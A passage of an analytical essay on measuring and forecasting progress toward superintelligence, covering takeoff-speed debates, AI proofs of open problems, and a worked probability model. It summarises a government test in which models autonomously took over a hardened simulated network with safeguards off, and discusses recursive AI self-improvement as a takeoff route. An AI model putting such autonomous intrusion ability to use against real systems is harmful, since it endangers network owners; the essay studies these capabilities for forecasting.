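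The first premise is also open to doubt. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, and only one relies on AI improving AI. The others are making AGI systems larger, finding a new approach to AI, and combining very large numbers of AI agents into something more capable than any single agent. People could pursue the first two of these without much help from AI, and they are already making AI systems larger.

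### Narrow results as evidence

The argument from evidence has two premises. Superhuman performance in one field, such as a calculator's at arithmetic, is no sign of general superintelligence, and every superhuman result so far has been in one field. So there has been no sign of general superintelligence, and the score should be zero.

The difficulty is saying how many fields would be enough. If one superhuman result isn't a sign of superintelligence, would results in ten unrelated fields be, or in forty out of fifty? Suppose the defender says forty. A system that is superhuman in thirty-nine has presumably come part of the way, and an index of progress ought to show it. If the defender insists on every field, no evidence short of a finished ASI could move the score, and the argument becomes the same as the one from the definition.

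The second premise is also ambiguous, because a narrow result can come from a general-purpose model. AlphaFold's success with proteins gave little reason to expect the same program to do well at anything else. A general-purpose model's success at proofs is more informative, because whatever made the model better at proofs may have made it better at other kinds of long, careful reasoning. To know how much more informative, someone would have to measure how far the improvement carried over.

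A defender can meet the objection by saying in advance what would count. A reasonable standard might require comparing a single system with experts on a list of tasks from many fields, fixed before testing. This would be expensive, but Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did something similar at a lower standard in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each job then gave over 60,000 ratings of the results.

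| Quality of the response, with no human edits | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| at least good enough to use | 60.0% |
| at least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

The share that was good enough to use varied less between occupations than one might expect, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair (the survey left out purely physical tasks). Being better than an average worker falls far short of being better than every expert, and models have improved since the survey, whose data end in 2025. But the same method could measure how broad superhuman performance is if it used the best people in each field as the standard instead of the average worker. The result might be 1% or 20%. If it were zero, the defender of a zero would have real evidence for it, which nobody has at present.

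### Discipline in scoring

The remaining reason is about scoring and doesn't depend on any claim about AI. AI companies benefit when people believe that superintelligence is close, and if a score gives partial credit, people have a reason to argue that the latest announcement deserves some. The same achievement can also count twice, since a model that becomes very good at mathematics raises an AGI score and could raise an ASI score for much the same reason. An ASI score that can't move before AGI avoids both problems, which is the argument for keeping it at zero.

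Both problems are real. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Thompson's orange marks are a fair example of what happens when partial credit is too easy to get.

The cost is that the index gives no warning before it jumps. Worse, the jump would come from the rule rather than from AI. A simpler example shows how this happens. Take a task with ten steps, all of which have to go right:

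| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who saw only the completed tasks would think AI had gone from nearly useless to very good, while someone who saw the individual steps would think it had been fairly good from the start. Mertens and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation for earlier reports that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. An ASI score held at zero until AGI is an extreme case of the same effect, because a system has to meet every requirement for AGI before anything it does counts.

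The AGI score does provide the warning in the meantime, as a defender might say, but only while it is rising. It stops doing so once it nears its ceiling. Thompson's AGI figure did not change when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture.

An index can have most of the same discipline without holding superintelligence at zero. Its operators can write the criteria in advance, count only complete achievements that someone outside the company has checked, and count each event once. A designer who doesn't want to measure ASI before AGI could print a dash instead of a zero, since nobody would mistake a dash for a measurement. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals rather than relying on any one number.

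### Whether weaker versions come first

How much progress a score of zero would leave out depends on how AI approaches superintelligence. If weaker versions of each superhuman ability appear years earlier, there will be plenty of progress to record before AGI. If ability instead rises sharply once AI passes some threshold, a very low score might be accurate until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

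Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (how to make AI do what people intend), argued for the gradual picture in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. A somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have an enormous effect on the world, so weaker systems should have transformed the economy before the extremely powerful one arrives. Christiano accepts that history contains exceptions, and regards nuclear weapons as the biggest.

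Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano turned this into a falsifiable prediction that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

People call this a "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading because a gradual takeoff could still take only a few years. Another Astral Codex Ten post, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

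Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, expects thresholds. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains them with nuclear fission. Suppose each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron produces a chain that dies out, with a total of

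1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* passes 1, the sum has no limit, and the reaction runs away until something stops it. The uranium on either side of the line is nearly the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI which builds better AI could behave in a similar way.

Their other main example is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the moon. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for skill with technology, so there was no pressure for chimpanzees to become even slightly good at it. AI companies, however, are trying to make every model as useful as they can, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

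Yudkowsky isn't reassured by this because, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that a fairly small change to a brain can bring general ability in many areas at once. AI developers might come across a similar change. He also rejects the second step of Christiano's argument, since he thinks a system with 95% of the technology might not have even 10% of the effect. He agrees that there will be some kind of precursor but thinks it might exist only briefly, just as the first nuclear reactor was nearly critical an hour before it was critical.

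The fission example also shows that people can have warning of a threshold if they know what to measure. An index based on the energy released would stay near zero until *k* was very close to 1, while an index based on *k* itself would rise steadily all the way. People know what to measure for uranium, but the If Anyone Builds It supplement points out that they don't know what to measure for intelligence.

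The historical record offers some support to both sides. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search through 37 technological trends that found ten events that each abruptly added more progress than another century of the old trend would have brought. AI Impacts, the research group behind the search, deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps (AI Impacts, 2015), so such jumps are probably rarer among technological trends in general. Sudden jumps of that size are therefore uncommon, but too common to rule one out for AI on general grounds.

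Recent evidence suggests that AI progress is gradual, at least for office work. Mertens and colleagues found that it resembles a rising tide, which lifts performance on tasks of every length, rather than a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a particular length. Success rates were only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, and newer models had improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

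This is good evidence against the idea that AI always improves in leaps, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. In earlier work, the AI evaluation group METR found that success rates fall much more steeply as tasks get longer for software and research tasks, which matter most if AI is going to build better AI. Sarma and colleagues also warn that extrapolating a trend assumes it won't break, so we can't conclude from a smooth curve that no break is coming.

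Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to find one disagreement they could check. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that this met the bet's condition.

Christiano calculated that this earned Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, so the two disagreed less than the labels suggest.

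Even so, it isn't clear that the medal was a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems were already close to that level. Two months before the medal, Google had announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. Christiano had also noted beforehand that the bet would provide little evidence about crowded fields, where he expects the smoothest progress, because few people had been working on AI for proving theorems.

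The two views have different implications for an index kept before AGI:

| What the index records | If weaker versions come first | If there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| abilities, task by task | rises for years before ASI | may also rise for years, without showing how near the threshold is |
| events in the world | rises before ASI, as weaker AI changes the economy | stays low until ASI is very near or already here |
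| nothing until AGI, then ASI | hides years of progress | looks accurate for a long time, and gives no warning |

Thompson's checklist mostly records events in the world. He forecast that it would hardly move and then jump, which fits the threshold view much better than Christiano's view. The two items he credited in May 2026 are weak evidence against that forecast, since a proof can appear without any change in the economy.

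But the threshold view does not support holding the score at zero as a guide to action. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be reckless to wait until AI is slightly better than people at everything. They compare waiting to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken "when they're halfway to the moon". They worry that people could not judge from a low score how much time was left.

The threshold view also gives no reason to tie the score to AGI in particular. AI might cross an important threshold when it becomes good enough at AI research, which could happen while robots still struggle with physical tasks such as assembling furniture. Or the threshold might depend on an invention that comes ten years after AI has met every common definition of AGI. Holding the score at zero until AGI would start the count at the right time only if the threshold happened to fall at the index designer's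 chosen standard for AGI. Those standards range from matching the median human to discovering general relativity.

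## Superhuman results that came before AGI

Thompson counted AGI as still one percentage point away in November 2026. By then, AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it sometimes miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. Anyone who expected superhuman results only after AGI has to explain both facts, and the explanation depends on how good the successes are and how bad the failures are.

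### Open problems in mathematics

Progress in mathematics is hard to measure because nobody agrees on how much a theorem is worth. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, concluded that AI had probably sped up mathematics, but it offered only a crude measure, the rate at which problems on famous lists such as David Hilbert's are solved.

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked a broader list of open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. A frequently mentioned problem isn't necessarily difficult, but many people have had a chance to solve it.

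The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero, which in turn determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In October, OpenAI published an AI proof that ruled out counterexamples in a quarter of the region where they could have been. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

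Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight.

Lists of solved problems leave out the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports how many problems were attempted for the largest single batch of results, which OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Nobody had solved these problems before, and most of the results took about three hours of computing each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

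A smaller test in June used problems chosen in advance. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten research problems, and that seven of the problems received a passing answer from at least one system.

### A proof about addition and multiplication

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, from November, shows what kind of problem AI can now solve. It concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a small square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, then

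determinant = *ad* − *bc*, permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For a larger table, the permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two numbers from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products.

A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but the determinant has a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant, so one can turn everything below the diagonal into zeros, then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. For 20 rows, this takes a few thousand steps. The shortcut relies on the minus signs. If both rows of a small table are *a*, *b*, the determinant is *ab* − *ba* = 0, but the permanent is 2*ab*, and subtracting one row from the other would change the permanent. With the best known method, the work for the permanent roughly doubles with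 every extra row, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains.

Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, which would mean that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains the formulas that can be computed with additions and multiplications in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of *n*, the size of the table. VNP also includes formulas that add up an enormous number of easy cases, as the permanent does. Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP. A proof that the classes differ must therefore show that no fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^10 or *n*^100, is always enough steps for the permanent. This is difficult because the proof must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

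*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a proof, wrote a 70-page paper about it and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published another AI proof about four hours after Anthropic did. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the two proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't settle the better-known question of P versus NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in ways that the formulas in VP ≠ VNP can't.

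On this one task, AI did better than everyone who had worked on the problem in 47 years. That comes close to the highest standard for ASI, which requires a system to outperform large organisations of experts. It isn't quite the same, because complexity theorists have never worked on a single conjecture as one well-coordinated team.

### The hardest simulated network

In cybersecurity, a test can give every model the same task and repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test, on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

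| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help. In April, the best result on a smaller, weakly defended network had been 3 successes in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview. The head of the AI Security Institute had expected it to be much longer before a model succeeded on the new network.

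The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

This result is also less clearly superhuman. The models were cheap and reliable, but skilled people break into well-defended networks too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on real software and hardware that shows more of the limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. Its higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that the designers' difficulty ratings don't quite match what is difficult for a model.

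### Easy questions and paid projects

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that AI models sometimes get wrong. One asks how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, with an original and three close variants in each group. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

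*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4% by that measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text.

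Much of the fall from 97% to 86% is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. People also miscount, so a careful person might not score much higher than 86% under this rule. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, so the exam can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. It does show that the model that took over the simulated network in all 12 runs still can't be trusted to read every sign.

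The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues (2025) in *Remote Labor Index*, measures something closer to a job. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

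Human level on this index is probably below 100%, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is probably more than two-fifths of the way there. If a second, equally good freelancer did every project again, judges would sometimes prefer the first one's work. Because ties count as successes, the second freelancer would score above 50%, though it is hard to guess how far above. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore still below professional level, but perhaps not by much.

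An average also hides which projects fail. A client who needs an animation can't use a model that does well at data analysis instead.

### Part of a superintelligence, or a narrow skill

These results could be the first pieces of ASI. If ASI means exceeding people in nearly all fields, AI has to surpass them field by field, and it seems to have done so in at least one part of mathematics. djbinder calls frontier AI "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems, and a 32-in-100 record justifies the word. These models are also general-purpose, and what they learn carries over to neighbouring fields. In October, Thompson logged an OpenAI model's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption in hundreds of papers about how slow certain computations must be. He also logged a Claude model that designed proteins to neutralise scorpion venom for a team with almost no background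 in biology. Of the 211 designs a laboratory made and tested, 17 bound to their targets.

The antivenom is impressive, but it isn't evidence of superhuman ability without a comparison with what experts in protein design would have produced. The same is true of most results outside mathematics. If someone divided human work into fifty fields, AI might have clearly beaten the best people in one or two of them as of December 2026. That is 2% to 4%, far short of "nearly all".

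The opposite reading is that AI has acquired a narrow skill that happens to look impressive. The best argument for this is that mathematicians do more than prove things. They also decide which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and explain results to one another. In nearly all of the famous cases, people had already posed the question. Somebody also has to make sense of the answers. About three weeks after OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it and gave an explicit algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he argues that people who dismiss them for this reason misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful.

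"Narrow" is still a strange word for a skill that covers most areas of mathematics. Unlike AlphaFold, which works on proteins, the model with this skill also writes software and drafts contracts.

### Fields with a quick check

Another explanation is that AI became superhuman first where computers can check its work. For example, a computer can check whether a proof in Lean compiles or whether an attacker controls a network. During training, the developer can automatically reward a model for each correct answer, millions of times. After training, a system can make many attempts at a problem and keep one that passes the check.

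The second advantage is larger than it sounds. A model with a 10% chance of finding a proof on each independent try has an 88% chance of finding at least one in 20 tries (1 − 0.9^20), and the checker picks it out. A model with a 97% chance of reading a sign correctly has only a 54% chance of reading 20 signs without a mistake (0.97^20). Part of the contrast between models' strong results in mathematics and their mistakes in reading signs therefore comes from different scoring rules, since one successful attempt is enough in mathematics, while *Humanity’s First Exam* penalises a system for its worst attempt.

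Most fields have no such checker. A freelancer's client has to look at the animation, and a wrong guess about what the client wanted may take days to discover. Even in some sciences with definite answers, confirming a result is slow. In October, a software engineer used Claude to find what looks like a planet 218 light-years away, and according to Thompson's log, a telescope can't confirm it until February 2027 at the earliest. If this explanation is right, superhuman results will stay concentrated in mathematics, programming and similar fields, and progress there will be a poor guide to progress towards ASI as a whole.

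Two pieces of evidence count against the strong version of this view. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have definite answers that a computer can mark, yet models still get some of them wrong, so easy checking isn't enough for AI to master a field. AI's score on the Remote Labor Index, where people have to judge the work, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Quick checks may affect which fields AI masters first more than which it can master at all. But the index measures parity with ordinary professionals, which AI could reach by learning from human examples, and those are no help in going beyond the best people.

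### Uneven capability and the order of milestones

AI's abilities vary from field to field, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier", so it may be a mistake to picture AGI and ASI as lower and higher rungs on a single ladder. In an interview with Epoch AI, from the time when an Olympiad gold medal was still a fair guide to what models could do, Daniel Litt discussed the possibility that AI's abilities would stay jagged for a long time even within mathematics.

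AI can produce superhuman results before it becomes AGI, the reverse of the order people expect, because its abilities are uneven. Suppose that on some scale of ability, the best experts in every field are 3 points above ordinary people, and AI is 5 points better in its best field than in its worst. When AI reaches the ordinary level in its worst field, and so becomes an AGI, it will already be 2 points above the experts in its best one. Superhuman results come before AGI whenever the spread of AI's abilities is wider than the gap between ordinary people and the best experts. Pocket calculators were a trivial case, since they were superhuman only at arithmetic. In 2026 AI achieved superhuman results in work that people regard as a high point of human intelligence, which is why the picture of a ladder from AGI up to superintelligence now seems misleading.

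Defenders of "AGI first, then ASI" can fairly answer that the slogan is about whole systems. No system in December 2026 exceeds people in nearly all fields, so ASI hasn't come before AGI, and it never could if every ASI is by definition also an AGI. But read this way, the slogan is nearly empty, because it can't be used to predict what AI will or won't do before AGI.

Unevenness seems to explain more of the evidence than the other readings, and it is compatible with them, since quick checks and weak vision are both causes of it. It also means that the proofs are weak evidence about the gap between AGI and ASI. The date of AGI depends on AI's weakest required abilities, and the date of ASI depends on when nearly all of them surpass the best humans. The speed at which AI improves at the things it is still bad at would be more useful for estimating the gap.

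## What a zero score says about the probability of superintelligence

A score of zero for ASI is compatible with almost any forecast, including that superintelligence will arrive soon. In January 2026, when Thompson's ASI count stood at 0/50, one reader could have thought ASI by 2032 very likely and another nearly impossible, without either disputing any item on the checklist. Getting from a score to a probability also requires estimates of how likely AGI is to arrive in each year and how long the gap between AGI and ASI is likely to be, which Thompson's scores don't provide.

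### Adding the gap to the date of AGI

If the thresholds are nested, so that every ASI is also an AGI, the date of ASI is the date of AGI plus a gap *G* of zero or more years:

*T*(ASI) = *T*(AGI) + *G*

The probability that ASI arrives by year *t* is then a sum over every year *a*, up to and including *t*, in which AGI might arrive:

P(ASI by *t*) = Σ P(AGI in year *a*) × P(*G* ≤ *t* − *a*)

Each term is the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year and ASI follows by *t*. This version of the formula assumes that the length of the gap between them doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

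If every ASI also counts as an AGI, ASI can't be more likely than AGI by the same date. A forecaster who gives ASI the higher probability has made a mistake or is using definitions under which an ASI might not count as an AGI.

The formula also shows that, while there is no AGI, zero is the right probability for ASI arriving at that moment, unless a single new system crosses both thresholds at once. The probability of ASI arriving later can still be high. Similarly, a traveller with a connecting flight has no chance of reaching the final destination while the first plane is in the air, but may have a 95% chance of being there by tomorrow evening. Read as a probability, the zero is only the chance of ASI arriving right now, and most people who ask about superintelligence want to know the chance that it arrives by some later date.

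### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 (30%), 2031 (40%) or 2036 (30%), and ASI follows 1 year (40%), 4 years (40%) or 10 years (20%) later, with the same probabilities for the gap whenever AGI arrives. For each of the nine combinations, the table gives the year ASI would arrive and the probability of that combination.

| AGI arrives in | Gap of 1 year (40%) | Gap of 4 years (40%) | Gap of 10 years (20%) |
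|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (30%) | 2029: 12% | 2032: 12% | 2038: 6% |
| 2031 (40%) | 2032: 16% | 2035: 16% | 2041: 8% |
| 2036 (30%) | 2037: 12% | 2040: 12% | 2046: 6% |

Three of the combinations bring ASI by the end of 2032, and their probabilities add up to 12% + 12% + 16% = 40%.

If AGI arrives in 2028, only the top row is left. The probability of ASI by 2032 then rises to 80%, because ASI arrives by that year unless the gap is 10 years.

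Suppose instead that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. The top row drops out, leaving two rows that made up 70% of the original probability. The probability of AGI in 2031 therefore rises from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%. ASI by 2032 would then require a one-year gap, which has a 40% probability, so the probability of ASI by 2032 falls to 57% × 40%, or about 23%.

An index that holds ASI at zero until AGI arrives is at zero in all three cases: at the outset, on the day AGI arrives in 2028, and at the end of 2030 with no AGI yet. It is still at zero if 2031 also passes without AGI. ASI by 2032 is then impossible, but ASI by 2040 still has a probability of 80%. Readers can infer from the zero only that AGI hasn't arrived, and they can already see that from the AGI score beside it.

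If AGI failed to appear, real forecasters would cross out a row and also treat the delay as evidence about the remaining dates. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project said that if full automation of coding starts to look further away, forecasters might become less confident about the date and spread the remaining probability over more years, partly because computing power and the research workforce are projected to grow more slowly in later years.

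The table is needed because adding the median gap to the median date for AGI does not always give the median date for ASI. It does in the example, where the median date for AGI is 2031, the median gap is 4 years and the median date for ASI is 2035, but this is a coincidence. If the gap were 1 year with probability 60% and 10 years with probability 40%, the median gap would be 1 year, and adding it to 2031 would give 2032. But the probability of ASI by 2032 would be only 42%, and the true median would be 2037. Means can be added in this way, but forecasters usually publish medians.

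### When the gap depends on the date

The example assumes that the gap is unrelated to the date of AGI, which is convenient but probably wrong. Forecasters often estimate one without the other, though. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) predicts only dates. Its model treats writing software and choosing good experiments as a single skill, so it can't predict how much progress would speed up once AI became superhuman at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) instead assumes that a superhuman coder (an AI better and much faster than a company's best engineers at any coding task) arrives in March 2027, and estimates a median of about a year from then to ASI.

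That estimate, which they have since replaced, was for one starting date. Nothing in it says how long the gap would be if the same milestone arrived in 2033. A forecaster who thinks the date matters needs a separate gap distribution for each year in which AGI might arrive:

P(ASI by *t*) = Σ P(AGI in year *a*) × P(*G* ≤ *t* − *a*, given AGI in year *a*)

There are reasons to expect a short gap if AGI arrives early. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modelled the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. If AGI needs only a little more computing power than today's largest training runs, those two points can't be far apart. Developers would also reach the 20% point while their largest training run still used a small share of the world's AI chips, so they could cover much of the remaining distance by buying more chips.

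Davidson's median guess was that AGI would take 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the work, shows how the result changes if the median is 10^31 instead:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Median of 10^36 operations | Median of 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
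| under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

This period ends at AGI, so the figures don't measure the gap between AGI and ASI. But AI Futures found a similar pattern later in the process. In 17% of all simulations of its December 2025 model, once AI had automated AI research, each doubling of AI's boost to research took less than about 70% as long as the one before. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the figure was 35%. Some of this pattern comes from the modellers' assumption that an AI that improves quickly at coding will tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments too.

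Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that model, isn't sure it has the direction right. If AGI comes late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power, and the first methods that work may use it very inefficiently. Both would leave a lot of room for rapid improvement, which suggests a shorter gap after a later AGI. But politics could lengthen the gap, since a later AGI gives governments more time to pass laws that slow its successors.

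The example can show how much this matters if the chances of the three gaps vary with the date AGI arrives, while their overall values stay at 40%, 40% and 20%. In an "early is fast" version, gaps of 1, 4 and 10 years have probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% if AGI arrives in 2028, and 20%, 40% and 40% if it arrives in 2036. A "late is fast" version swaps the figures for 2028 and 2036. In both versions, the probabilities if AGI arrives in 2031 remain 40%, 40% and 20%.

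| Version | ASI by 2029 | ASI by 2032 | ASI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap unrelated to date | 12% | 40% | 86% |
| early is fast | 18% | 46% | 80% |
| late is fast | 6% | 34% | 92% |

The forecast for 2032 moves by only six percentage points in either direction, although the assumptions are fairly extreme. The disagreement would matter much more once AGI had arrived. If AGI arrived in 2028, the probability of ASI by 2032 would be 100% in the "early is fast" version and 60% in the other.

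### When superintelligence could come first

The gap between AGI and ASI can be negative if a system can qualify as ASI without qualifying as AGI. Thompson's definitions allow this, because he requires a body for AGI but doesn't clearly require one for ASI.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine reaches expert level in practically every field one year before any robot meets the standard for AGI. The probabilities of the other gaps shrink in proportion, to 36%, 36% and 18%. The probability of ASI by 2032 rises slightly, from 40% to 43%. More importantly, the absence of AGI no longer rules out ASI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the probability that ASI already exists is about 6% (0.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.7). An index that held ASI at zero until AGI arrived would then show zero even though ASI existed, perhaps because no robot could yet assemble a wardrobe.

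The formula still works if the sum includes years after *t* and the gap distribution includes negative numbers, but forecasting ASI directly would usually be simpler.

### What a useful tracker would publish

Anyone building a tracker to inform people about superintelligence would first have to specify which events it tracks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a system with particular abilities to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz also uses "superintelligence" for an AI that could do all digital tasks, or even for one that could take over only AI research, both of which AI Futures places below ASI.

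The tracker would then publish a full probability distribution for the date of AGI and another for the gap, split by date if the forecaster thinks they are related. With the invented numbers above, the line at the top of each issue could be:

*AGI: 30% by 2030, 70% by 2035. Gap: 40% within 1 year, 80% within 4 years. ASI: 40% by 2032, 86% by 2040.*

This is hardly longer than "0/50 (no expected movement until post-AGI)", and a reader can check it. It should also include how the forecaster arrived at the figures, because the wording of the question can affect them. AI Futures cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' answers differed greatly depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year.

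A forecast should also state its assumptions about policy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and decided that all their forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable choice, but a reader who wants to know what will actually happen also needs the probability of a slowdown. If the 40% in the worked example assumes no deliberate slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a halt that would keep ASI from arriving by 2032, the probability of ASI by 2032 is 0.75 × 40%, or 30%.

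Forecasters can state their assumptions about the gap even when they have little evidence. In the same update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's estimates of the time from fully automated coding to AI that equals the top experts. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, Halstead capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, Halstead also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Halstead then reweighted the simulations to match a separate forecast of when automated coding would arrive, which amounts to using the formula above while keeping the link between the date and the gap. The caps and the minimum are guesses, but they are explicit, so readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

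The last thing to publish is a list of early signs, with a note on which distribution each would change. The notes are needed because people can agree about the achievements and still disagree about the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI later without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they consider benchmarks a poorer guide to AGI. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

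| Early sign | Effect on the date of AGI | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes much longer software projects unaided | earlier | little by itself |
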